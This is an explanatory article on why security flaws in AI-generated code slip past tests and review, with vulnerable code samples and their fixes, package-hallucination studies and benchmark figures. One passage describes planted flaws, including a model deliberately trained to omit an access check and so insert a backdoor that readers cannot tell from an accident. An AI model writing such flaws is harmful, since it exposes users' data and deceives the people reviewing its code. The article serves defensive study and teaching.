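# Hidden security flaws in AI-generated code: why review misses them and how they are found

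## What makes a security flaw in generated code hard to see

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend to allow, such as reading another customer's records or running commands on the owner's server. A hidden vulnerability is one that a competent reviewer could easily overlook. Language models now write a large share of new code and, like human programmers, they produce vulnerabilities, often in code that runs correctly and reads well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve model-generated code, and starts from the observation that passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure.

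Security specialists sort vulnerabilities by the kind of mistake behind them. They commonly use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list maintained by the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit. CWE-89, for instance, is SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as an instance that an attacker can exploit in a specific product. One CWE number can therefore apply to thousands of vulnerabilities.

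A check for vulnerabilities, whether done by a person reading the code or a program scanning it, can go wrong in two ways. A miss (or false negative) is a real vulnerability that the check fails to report. A false alarm (or false positive) is a report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist. False alarms take up people's time, but people see them, whereas a miss goes unnoticed until someone exploits the flaw or finds it by other means.

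### An invoice that any customer can read

Suppose a company wants its customers to be able to open their invoices on its website. A model writes this function in Python:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
    return jsonify(invoice.to_dict())
```

The first line links the function to a web address that ends in an invoice number. The second blocks anyone who has not logged in. The function then fetches the invoice with that number from the database and returns it, without checking that it belongs to the person who asked for it. Ana can log in and open her own invoice, number 1041, but if she changes the number in the address to 1042, she gets Ben's.

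The repair changes one line, the one that fetches the invoice:

```python
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id, owner_id=current_user.id).first_or_404()
```

Now the database looks for an invoice that has the requested number and belongs to the logged-in user. Ana's request for 1042 finds nothing, so she sees the same "not found" page she would see if the invoice did not exist.

The flawed version confuses authentication with authorization, a distinction the word "login" tends to blur. It establishes who the caller is (authentication) but never checks whether that caller may have this invoice (authorization). This is CWE-639, "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", where the key is the invoice number. Programmers also call it an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object level authorization (BOLA), though neither term has quite the same scope.

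MITRE's *CWE-639* illustrates the weakness with nearly the same case. Its sample code builds the database query in a way that prevents SQL injection, so a reader who checks for that well-known vulnerability will find that the programmer has dealt with it. The website lists only the user's own invoices, and the programmer has relied on that list to restrict access. An attacker can bypass the list and send any invoice number. MITRE recommends checking the user's privileges every time data is accessed.

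*ABSENTIA* (Arlindo L., 2026), which presents a tool for finding broken access control, also uses an invoice function as an example. The paper places two vulnerable functions behind the same login check. In one, untrusted input flows to a dangerous operation, and a conventional scanning rule can trace the flow. The other returns an invoice without checking who owns it. The same sort of rule can't detect this flaw, because it depends on a fact specific to the application, that invoices belong to particular customers. In its entry for CWE-639, however, MITRE rates automated scanning as highly effective, though it says only that scanners find "some instances". That rating is hard to reconcile with the paper's example unless someone has first given the scanner the ownership rule.

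### From request to merge

On GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, changes to a program usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the code base. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request gathers the changed lines, reviewers' comments and the results of automated checks in one place. Someone merges the change once the required reviews and checks are complete.

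Pull requests increasingly come from coding agents, language models that edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human help. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a typical description. The agent takes a task and works for at most 59 minutes in its own temporary environment, where it can explore the existing code, make changes, run the tests and open a pull request. A programmer using an older assistant inside an editor is present while the code is written, but an agent works in the background, so the person responsible may first see the code when it is finished.

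In the invoice example, someone types "let customers open an invoice by its number", and the agent writes the function and runs the tests, which pass. By default, GitHub then runs several security checks on the agent's code. CodeQL, a static analysis tool, examines the code without running it and looks for known patterns of vulnerability. Another check compares any newly added outside packages with a database of security advisories, and a third searches for passwords and access keys left in the code. Copilot code review, a language model, also reviews the code. The agent tries to fix any problems these checks find before it completes the pull request. A human must then review the change and merge it. Neither the agent nor the person who requested the change can approve it.

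These checks protect the five-line invoice function less than their number suggests. The function adds no outside package and contains no password, so two of the scans don't apply to it. It also passes the tests, as the next part explains. That leaves CodeQL, the reviewer model (a separate model from the one that wrote the code) and the human reviewer, each of which would have to detect that a comparison is missing.

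### Why the tests pass

A functional test is a short program that checks whether code does what somebody asked for. The obvious test for the invoice page logs in as Ana, requests invoice 1041 and checks that the right amount comes back. Both the flawed function and the repaired one pass this test.

The classic account of this problem, *Testing for Software Security* (Thompson and Whittaker, 2002), uses two overlapping circles, one for what a program is supposed to do and one for what it actually does. Ordinary bugs lie in the part of the first circle outside the second, where the program does the wrong thing or leaves something out. Testers are good at finding those. Security flaws tend to lie in the part of the second circle outside the first, where the program does something nobody asked for. The paper's example is a media player that plays every file correctly but also writes an unencrypted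 copy to temporary storage. Someone testing the player hears the music and sees no reason to look further. Similarly, the invoice function can return Ben's invoice to Ana.

The company surely wanted invoices to stay private, so the function does fail its specification. Once somebody writes the ownership rule down, the flaw becomes an ordinary bug, and a test that logs in as Ana and requests Ben's invoice will expose it. The security writer Bruce Schneier therefore goes too far when he claims in *Why Computers Are Insecure* that "no amount of functional testing can ever uncover a security flaw". But somebody has to think of the second customer before they can write the rule, and people who ask an agent for a feature mostly describe what it should do.

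*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle coding requests that don't mention security. The researchers took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six current agents to rewrite it from a description of its function. Hidden functional tests then checked whether the new code worked, and hidden security tests attacked the running program. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but no agent produced code that was both working and secure in more than 25.1%. These results show how much more often agents can produce working code than code that is also secure. They do not give the rate of flaws in everyday code, because the researchers favoured difficult cases.

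In one attempt from that benchmark, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files written in YAML, a text format for structured data. It read eleven files for context and wrote a class of 207 lines. It tested with some care whether imports worked, writing its own tests, finding and fixing a bug in the handling of corrupt archives, and expanding its test set from 27 checks to 33. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the YAML reader that the model had chosen loads program classes named by tags in an uploaded file. Two rival models chose the restricted version of the same reader and passed every test.

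A model can also omit a security check when it has the information it needs. In one experiment in *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote programs that reassemble a network message from fragments. The protocol notes included the rule on overlapping fragments. Three of the programs only sorted the fragments and joined them, and they passed the full public test suite. Attacks on them succeeded in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attempts. In another condition, the model included an explicit check for overlap, and attacks succeeded in 0 of 9, 2 of 9 and 0 of 9 attempts. The public tests gave credit for correct reassembly but none for refusing a bad message. These are small numbers from one model and one protocol, but the mechanism is clear in the code.

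Tests may even make generated code less secure. The same researchers had the model MiniMax-2.5 write a program that handles web traffic. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time in a condition where it had functional tests and passed them all. Their explanation is that an agent that repairs code until the tests pass can introduce a new weakness in the part it repairs. The rate fell back to 25% in a further condition, so the effect is possible but not established.

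The flaw in such code is often a missing line. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of agents on security tasks and confirmed 170 cases in which the result passed its functional checks but was insecure. In 48.2% of those, the agent had left out a required security control. The rest had inadequate defences or new vulnerabilities. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model by 2026 standards, so the proportions may have shifted. The study could also have missed some flaws, because a human reviewer looked only at cases that a scanner or a scoring rule had flagged, and both could easily miss an omission like the one in the invoice function.

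In one of their cases, a failed repair looked convincing. The agent was asked to fix code that built a system command from outside input. It added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables, but it kept the dangerous call. The tests used harmless text and got the expected output. Anyone who skimmed the change would have seen a new safety check on that input.

Some vulnerabilities are hard to see because the code containing them rarely runs. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, argues that the ones that matter most usually sit behind long chains of unlikely conditions, such as an error handler that almost never runs. A search that finds nothing is then weak evidence that the code is safe, because searches often fail to reach such places. The invoice flaw, by contrast, is in code that runs on every request for an invoice, perhaps thousands of times a day, and it goes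 unnoticed because the result looks right to whoever made the request. Livshits also observes that most security fixes are one or two lines long and confined to one place, as in the invoice function, but a short fix doesn't mean the flaw was easy to see.

### Accidents and planted flaws

The flaws described so far were accidents, in which a model left out a check that nobody had requested or picked the less safe of two tools. A planted flaw is a hidden vulnerability that someone caused on purpose, for example by tampering with the model that wrote the code. This distinction is older than language models. InterPARES Trust's glossary entry for *vulnerability* includes flaws caused by inadequate design or incomplete debugging, as well as malicious ones, such as an inserted Trojan horse. Attackers can also deliberately exploit accidental flaws, and usually don't need to plant any. Several definitions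 in the US government's NIST glossary entry for *vulnerability* cover weaknesses that someone exploits deliberately or triggers by chance.

An older paper, *Testing*, describes code that an insider implants during development to subvert the system. The code might lie dormant until the program receives a message containing the phrase "attack at dawn", which would look strange to anyone who read the program. But a planted flaw can also look ordinary. The five lines of the invoice function could come from a model trained on many tutorials without an ownership check, or from a model that somebody had deliberately trained to leave the check out. The code would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not tell from reading it whether the flaw was planted.

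Nearly all the measured flaws are accidental. In the three experiments above, researchers gave models ordinary tasks to study how they behave without interference. It is therefore sensible to assume at first that any particular flaw is an accident, and the repair is the same whatever the cause. The studies were not designed to find planted flaws, so they do not show that such flaws are rare.

### The order of the work

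Finding these flaws starts with learning the forms they take, since a reader who has never met CWE-639 (authorization bypass through a user-controlled key) will see only a tidy function with a login check. The next step is to estimate the base rate, the share of changes that contain a vulnerability before anyone checks them, because a clean report is weaker evidence that the code is safe where flaws are common. Then a person reads the change, a static analysis tool scans it, a reviewer model assesses it, and someone runs the code with input an attacker would send. If a flaw looks deliberate, the investigation moves from the code to the model and its history. The last step is to combine the results and estimate how many vulnerabilities every check missed, which depends a good deal on whether the checks tend to miss the same ones.

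## The forms such flaws take

The CWE list has more than 900 entries, too many for a reviewer to keep in mind. Flaws fall into seven groups based on what makes them easy to overlook. For each group, a reviewer can ask a question that tends to expose the flaws in it.

| What hides the flaw | Question to ask of the code |
|---|---|
| A check is missing | Who else could send this request, with what values, and how often? |
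| Arithmetic fails at the edges | What are the smallest and largest values here, and does the result still fit? |
| An unsafe choice works | Would a specialist choose this today, and what happens if this line fails? |
| The flaw spans several functions | Where did this value come from, and did anyone make it safe for this use? |
| Timing | What could change between the check and the action? |
| The flaw is in someone else's package | Who publishes this, and does this version have known vulnerabilities? |
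| The screen misleads | Does the file contain the characters that the screen shows? |

The groups overlap, and a short function can belong to two of them.

### A missing check

Every line of the invoice function was correct, and the flaw was a comparison that nobody wrote. The same thing happens with amounts. This function moves money between two accounts:

```python
def transfer(sender, recipient, amount):
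    if amount > sender.balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    sender.balance -= amount
    recipient.balance += amount
```

The code works for an ordinary payment and refuses one that is too large, which are the two cases most people would test. But a sender can ask to transfer −500. That is less than the balance, so the transfer goes ahead, and subtracting −500 adds 500 to the sender's account and takes 500 from the recipient's. This is CWE-839, a range comparison without a minimum check. The fix is to accept an amount only if `0 < amount <= sender.balance`.

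Limits on repeated requests are even easier to forget, because each request looks normal on its own. Suppose a login page accepts a six-digit code and allows any number of guesses (CWE-307). At a hundred guesses a second, a program can try all million codes in under three hours. The page should count failures for each account, delay or lock further attempts after a few, and make the code expire. A reviewer who finds no limit in the function should also check the web server in front of it, where companies often put one.

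Small office scripts have gaps of this kind too. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for three such scripts each. The findings included web scrapers that fetched an address without checking whether it led into the company's own network (CWE-918) or followed "next page" links without limit. Only another AI tool, Claude Code, reviewed the scripts, with instructions to list at most five problems in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. The study is therefore useful as a collection of examples but of little use for comparing the three chatbots.

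### Arithmetic and boundaries

Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result too large to fit can wrap round to a small one. If a C program multiplies a record count by a record size to decide how much memory to reserve, a large enough count makes the product wrap (CWE-190). The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it (CWE-787).

Boundary errors are subtler, since the programmer has visibly thought about the boundary:

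```c
char name[16];
if (strlen(input) <= sizeof(name))
    strcpy(name, input);
```

The length check looks correct but accepts an input that is one byte too long. `strlen` doesn't count the zero byte that ends every C string, but `strcpy` copies it, so an input of exactly 16 characters writes 17 bytes into a space of 16. This is an off-by-one error (CWE-193), and changing `<=` to `<` repairs it. The code handles inputs of 15 and 17 characters correctly, so a test has to use exactly 16 characters to catch the error.

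Python's built-in integers grow as needed, but the fixed-size integers in numerical libraries can wrap around when they overflow. A reviewer who works mostly in Python may be out of the habit of checking for overflow.

### An unsafe choice that works

Many programming tasks have both a safe and an unsafe solution, and the two give results that look alike. Consider a website that emails a secret link to people who have forgotten their password. The first line below makes the secret part unsafely, and the second is the repair:

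```python
token = "".join(random.choices(string.ascii_letters, k=32))
token = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)
```

Tokens generated with Python's `random` module can't be distinguished by eye from those made with a secure generator, because both are long strings of jumbled characters. But `random` is meant for simulations, and someone who collects enough of its output can calculate what comes next (CWE-338).

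Password storage can have a similar flaw. A site should store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, and check logins against that. If it uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, every login will work, but the function is so fast that a thief who steals the database can try billions of guesses a second on a graphics card (CWE-916). The usual fix is to switch to Argon2, scrypt or bcrypt, which are deliberately slow. An older program may already use a fast hash, and a model that imitates the surrounding code will keep using it.

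*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes how two models responded to a prompt for a function that takes an image's name from a web address and returns the file. Gemini's function used the name as it arrived, so a visitor could request `../../etc/passwd` and receive a system file from outside the image folder, a flaw known as path traversal (CWE-22). The function did return an error if the name was empty, which a hurried reader could mistake for proper validation. IBM's watsonx called `send_from_directory`, a library function that refuses to return files from outside the folder. The models date from 2024, but the difference between the two approaches hasn't changed.

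Error handling contains unsafe choices as well:

```python
def may_open(user, document):
    try:
        return permissions.check(user, document)
    except Exception:
        return True
```

This code gives the right answer while the permission service is running, but when the service is down, it lets everyone open every document. Programmers call this failing open (CWE-636), and it is sometimes deliberate, to keep an outage from locking out the whole staff. For access to documents, the last line should return `False` and the program should record the error. Kahn and Hastings' reviewer flagged overly broad exception handlers in the email scripts from all three chatbots. A broad handler doesn't necessarily grant access, but it treats every unforeseen error the same way, so its response deserves careful review.

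### A flaw spread over several functions

Here are two functions from different files of one program:

```python
# forms.py
def clean(text):
    return html.escape(text)

# audit.py
def record_failure(name):
    log.write(f"login failed for {name}\n")
```

Log injection (CWE-117) can occur when a program passes a visitor's name through `html.escape` and then writes it to a log. `html.escape` makes text safe to show on a web page by replacing characters such as `<` that a browser would treat as code. Both steps work as intended, but `html.escape` leaves line breaks alone, so a visitor can submit a name containing a line break, and whatever follows it becomes a separate log entry. That entry might record a successful administrator login that never took place, which could mislead anyone who later investigates a break-in.

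The word "clean" causes much of the problem, because text is only ever safe for a particular use. The fix belongs in `record_failure`, which should either replace line breaks with visible codes before writing or use a log format that stores each value in its own field. Someone reviewing `audit.py` alone can't tell whether the line breaks in `name` have already been replaced, and a pull request that changes only `forms.py` won't show the log function.

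Email scripts have the same problem when they insert names and addresses from a spreadsheet into a message. A line break in the wrong cell can add a header to the email, such as one that names an extra recipient (CWE-93).

### A check that is out of date

The transfer function has a second flaw, which the repair for negative amounts doesn't fix. Suppose an account holds 100 and two requests to send 80 arrive together. The program checks each request against the balance of 100 before deducting either payment, so both go out. By the time it sends the second payment, the balance it checked is out of date. CWE-367 covers this pattern, which programmers call "time of check to time of use".

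In a database the usual repair combines the check and the action in a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - :amount
WHERE id = :sender AND balance >= :amount;
```

The program then checks how many rows changed. If none did, the account didn't have enough money and the transfer stops. The statement that credits the recipient should be in the same database transaction, so that the debit and credit either both happen or both fail.

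Files have this problem too. A script may check that a file is harmless and then open it by name, but another user of a shared folder can swap in a different file between the two steps. The name may also belong to a symbolic link, which redirects to another file (CWE-59). Kahn and Hastings report weaknesses involving such links in all three of their folder-sorting scripts. A safer script opens the file once, refusing links, and then checks and reads it through that open file. Whether the weakness matters depends on who can write to the folder, and in a private folder there may be nobody to exploit it.

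These flaws are hard to catch by testing because ordinary tests send one request at a time. A reviewer can find them in the code by marking the line that checks a condition and the line that acts on it, then asking what else might run between them.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made code that other people publish. Python programmers get theirs mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. When a model writes a program, it also names the packages the program needs, and it makes up some of the names.

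An attacker can ask models for code, collect the names of packages in it that don't exist, and publish malicious packages under those names. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a first upload. When a model later suggests one of those names to someone who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on that person's machine. Security specialists call this slopsquatting. The blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to an April 2025 conversation about registries' logs of failed requests, which would show the missing packages that people most often try to install.

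The founding study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025), collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages the models named did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten attempts. An attacker needs this repetition, because an attack using a name that appears only once will probably never reach a victim.

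Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked every package name against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were of packages that did not exist. The best of the five did about as well as the best model of 2024, but the one open model among them no longer did worse than the rest. Small models that people run on their own computers do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Showing the models relevant real packages beforehand cut this to 11.5%.

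When different models invent the same package name, a single registration of that name could reach the users of several companies' products. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes, while Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. The two findings are compatible when counting distinct names, since the 104 are under 5% of those in his data. But adding up his figures for mentions shows that they account for about 42% of all the times a model named a package that didn't exist. The share of mentions matters more to someone choosing which names to register.

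Earlier versions of his paper reported a higher figure, but 26 of the names on the earlier list came from correct code. Packages are easy to misjudge because the name in a Python `import` line can differ from the name in the registry. A program that imports `PIL`, for example, needs the package `pillow`. Someone who sees `import PIL` and installs a package called `pil` has misread correct code.

Few invented package names seem to have been registered so far. Churilov found that about 1% were registered within six months, some possibly by researchers or defenders. At least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

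In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido describes a case from January 2026 in which a model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, into `react-codeshift`, which had never existed. The name appeared in a set of model-written instruction files for coding agents, and people copied those files into 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name himself with a harmless package. After a burst of downloads by automated scanners on the first day, he saw one to four a day. He attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, though download counts alone can't prove it. In an earlier experiment, the researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under an invented name and counted over 30,000 downloads in three months, according to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply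 chain attack*.

Checking that a package exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered the name. It also misses cases where the package already existed but is the wrong one. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented names, and half of those it flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A scan against security advisories won't catch a malicious package that is too new to have one. The reviewer has to find out who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether the project's official documentation gives that exact name. MITRE's nearest entry for this flaw is CWE-1357, reliance on an insufficiently trustworthy component.

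### Real packages in bad versions

A genuine package can also introduce a vulnerability (CWE-1395). *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cryptography==41.0.3`, a line that specifies one version of a respected encryption library. That version installs normally but has seven entries in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities in specific products.

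When Wang and colleagues asked ten models to note a version beside each import, between 36.7% and 55.7% of the programs used at least one version with a known vulnerability. These rates are high because the researchers chose only tasks involving libraries that have had one. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability had been public before the model's training data ended, so missing information explains little of the problem. The models tended to use the same few popular releases, presumably because those are common in the tutorials they were trained on. Telling the models to be careful made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable versions from outside did.

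Coding agents can look up the current version of a dependency, but they don't always do so. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave 60 tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, working as agents. Opus chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek in 39%. Both did so every time with GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated jobs, but never with npm or PyPI packages, for which they mostly used install commands that fetch the newest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, and the agents typed `actions/checkout@v4` from memory when the newest release was 7.0.1. The researchers' tool, which blocks an outdated version before the agent can save it and names the current one, corrected over 90% of these cases.

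An outdated version isn't always vulnerable, though, and even the newest release can have a known vulnerability. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 stated a version for only about 176 of its package mentions, and the researchers assumed the newest release for the rest. Of the 1,000 programs, 281 had a known vulnerability. The stated versions can account for at most about 176 of these, so at least about 105 were vulnerable because of a newest release. A reviewer should look up the exact version in a vulnerability database as well as check its age.

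Package versions that don't exist cause less trouble, because installation fails and somebody notices. According to the trade site CiOL, Sonatype, which sells package management tools, found that 27.8% of 36,870 upgrades recommended by AI were to versions that don't exist.

### Text that misleads the eye

In the last group, the code on the screen differs from the code the compiler reads. Unicode, the standard for digital text, includes invisible control characters for mixing right-to-left scripts such as Arabic with left-to-right ones. In source code, these characters can make an editor show text in a different order from the file. A security check that appears to be active may be part of a comment, which the compiler ignores. Specialists call this Trojan Source. A related trick uses lookalike letters, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a", to make two different functions seem to have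 the same name. MITRE covers lookalikes in CWE-1007.

A person can't find these by reading more carefully, but software finds them easily. GitHub shows a warning above any file that contains the reordering characters. The editor Visual Studio Code highlights invisible and ambiguous characters by default, the Rust compiler rejects reordering characters in comments and text strings, and recent versions of the C compiler GCC warn about them. On a Linux machine, this command lists every line that contains one:

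```
grep -rnP "[\x{202A}-\x{202E}\x{2066}-\x{2069}]" .
```

Some hits will be harmless, such as those in a file of Hebrew translations. In program logic, these characters have almost no legitimate use, and the fix is to delete the line and retype it. They can be copied in accidentally with text from a web page, but they are a stronger reason to suspect a planted flaw than anything in the other six groups.

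### What current models handle well and badly

The most recent breakdown by weakness comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that Veracode's autumn 2026 tests showed the first clear improvement in over a year, mostly because models had become better at preventing cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a visitor's text as code (CWE-80). Models made no comparable progress on log injection. According to Veracode, this is because a model can prevent cross-site scripting by recognizing a familiar pattern, whereas preventing log injection requires following data through several functions. That explanation fits the difference between the third and fourth groups, but it rests on a comparison of very few weaknesses, and models may also have seen far more examples of escaped web pages than of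 escaped logs.

Telling a model which weakness to avoid doesn't reliably prevent it. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for secure code and named the weakness to avoid. On average, 23% of the programs still had a detectable flaw, though the researchers had chosen the prompts because they provoke flaws.

"Detectable" here means that Semgrep, a static analysis tool, had a rule that matched the flaw. Most breakdowns are similarly limited to what their tools or tests look for. Veracode tests for four weaknesses, none of which is a missing ownership check, an overflow or a race between two requests. Morkonda and colleagues set out to count twelve, but CodeQL's existing queries found no instances of six of them, so they used GPT-4o to look for those instead. One of the six was missing authentication, which belongs to the first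 group. Missing checks made up nearly half of the insecure results that Bai and colleagues confirmed by hand in code from an older model. They are probably still among the most common flaws in generated code, and they are the ones that automated counts are most likely to leave out.

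## How often generated code is vulnerable, and why

Reported rates of vulnerability in AI-generated code range from under 3% to 45%. Most of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, rather than from how good the models are. Some tested short functions and others searched whole pull requests, and they defined a flaw very differently.

### Veracode's tests

Veracode has tested models on a standard set of 80 programming tasks since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes five tasks for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography (CWE-327). In each task the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Both a secure and an insecure version would work. Veracode's own scanner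 then examines the code, and the model passes if the scanner finds no flaw.

In the first round, models failed 45% of the tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025). The average pass rate barely changed over the next year, but in October 2026 Veracode (2026) reported that it had risen from 56% to 62%. Of the 18 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73% each, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored lowest, at 44%. Veracode calls 73% a record and gives the previous high as 68%, but in November 2025 it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025). On those figures, the best score has risen by one percentage point in a year, while more of the other models have caught up.

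Across the four weaknesses Veracode tested, models passed 84% of the tasks for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, but only 18% for cross-site scripting and 13% for log injection. The overall pass rate therefore depends more on the choice of weaknesses than on the choice of model. It would be about 85% if Veracode had tested only the first two weaknesses, and about 15% if it had tested only the last two.

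The breakdowns also don't match the headline figure. The 18 models' scores average 62%, but the four weaknesses average 51% and the four languages 53%. The breakdowns may include older models, but Veracode doesn't explain the difference in its release. The company credits most of the six-point gain to cross-site scripting. Its co-founder Chris Wysopal had put that category at 15% after the July round (Wysopal, in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*), so it has risen by three points, which would raise the average of four categories by less than one point.

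Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits from figures that make scanning look necessary. Wysopal recommends a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner over an expensive model with no checks. That may be good advice, but the benchmark can't support it, because it counts as flaws only what Veracode's scanner reports, and the same scanner would therefore catch every one. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) also points out that the tests use bare models, without the tools and reviews that surround a coding agent.

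### Pull requests in real projects

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, all in public GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars. Five AI agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened 33,596 of them. Humans opened the other 4,027, in repositories where agents also worked.

A script searched the added lines for text patterns linked to eight weaknesses, such as passwords written into the code and calls to `eval`, which runs text as code. The search covered only the 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'.

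Text patterns are a crude measure. Kraishan's first pattern for path traversal also matched ordinary import lines, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until the pattern was corrected. Patterns can also flag a dummy password that gives no access. They can't detect missing code, so they would count the function that shows Ben's invoice to Ana as clean.

The agents' lead over humans is also narrow, coming mostly from two patterns, passwords in the code (0.9% for agents against 2.2% for humans) and `eval`-style calls (0.2% against 0.8%). When Kraishan sorted the pull requests into five groups by size, the agents did better only among the largest. The data suggest that agents were no worse than humans on these patterns, but don't show much evidence that they were safer.

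The agents differed more from one another than they did as a group from humans. The share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Codex supplied well over half of the agents' pull requests in this part of the study, so the combined figure of 2.9% mainly describes Codex. Claude Code supplied only 241. Its pull requests were also far longer, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 to 96 for the other groups, and a longer change has more places for a pattern to occur. Dividing by the number of lines doesn't fully remove this effect, because more than nine in ten pull requests contain no pattern and so have a rate of zero whatever their length.

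Kraishan also followed the merged changes for 90 days. Project members reverted 11.5% of the changes written by humans, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' revert rates did not differ measurably from the human rate. Reverts are weak evidence about security, though, because people undo changes for many reasons, and a flaw that nobody has noticed doesn't prompt a revert.

The human review records cover only agents' pull requests, including 5.4% of Codex's and 51.2% of Copilot's. Copilot's pull requests received the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes. Claude Code's pull requests, which were the longest and had the most suspicious patterns, waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents' pull requests, plausibly because of their length.

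### Labelled files and published vulnerabilities

Researchers can also study files labelled with an AI tool's name. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) summarizes Schreiber and Tippe's analysis of 7,703 such files in public GitHub repositories. The analysis found the highest vulnerability rates in Python. Surikov reports that 12.1% of files had a detectable weakness, but it is unclear whether this refers to all the files or only the Python ones. A label shows that somebody used a tool, but not how many of the lines the tool wrote or what a person changed afterwards, and the sample leaves out AI-written files that nobody labelled.

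Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces published vulnerabilities back to the code that caused them. The group covered 46,831 advisories from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, linked 78 vulnerabilities to code from an AI tool, and rated 43 of those high or critical. Each link requires a fix, which points to the faulty lines, and a trace of the tool in the project's history, but only 24% of the advisories came with a fix.

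Traces of AI authorship are easy to lose. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the group's Hanqing Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. The researchers could confirm an AI link in only about 20 of those advisories. Extrapolating from such projects, Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the confirmed count. Zhao also warns against treating the count as a ratio. Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives the share of advisories with a proven AI link. Calculating how often AI-written code is vulnerable would require knowing how much of it exists, which the project did not measure.

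The monthly count of AI-linked vulnerabilities rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because monthly disclosures of all vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The AI-linked count grew much faster, but growing use of tools that mark their output as AI-generated would have that effect even if the code were no worse.

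The list is more useful for showing which kinds of flaw occur. Of the ten recent cases shown, five are in OpenClaw. In one, the program let everyone in if an administrator switched on the list of permitted users but left it empty, which is the failing-open mistake (CWE-636). In another, the program recognized permitted users by their display names, which an attacker can change, instead of by fixed account numbers. Veracode's four weaknesses include neither flaw, and Kraishan's text patterns would miss both. The confirmations warrant some caution because the site lists GPT-5.4 as the verifier of all ten and warns that its results may contain errors.

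### Why the figures differ

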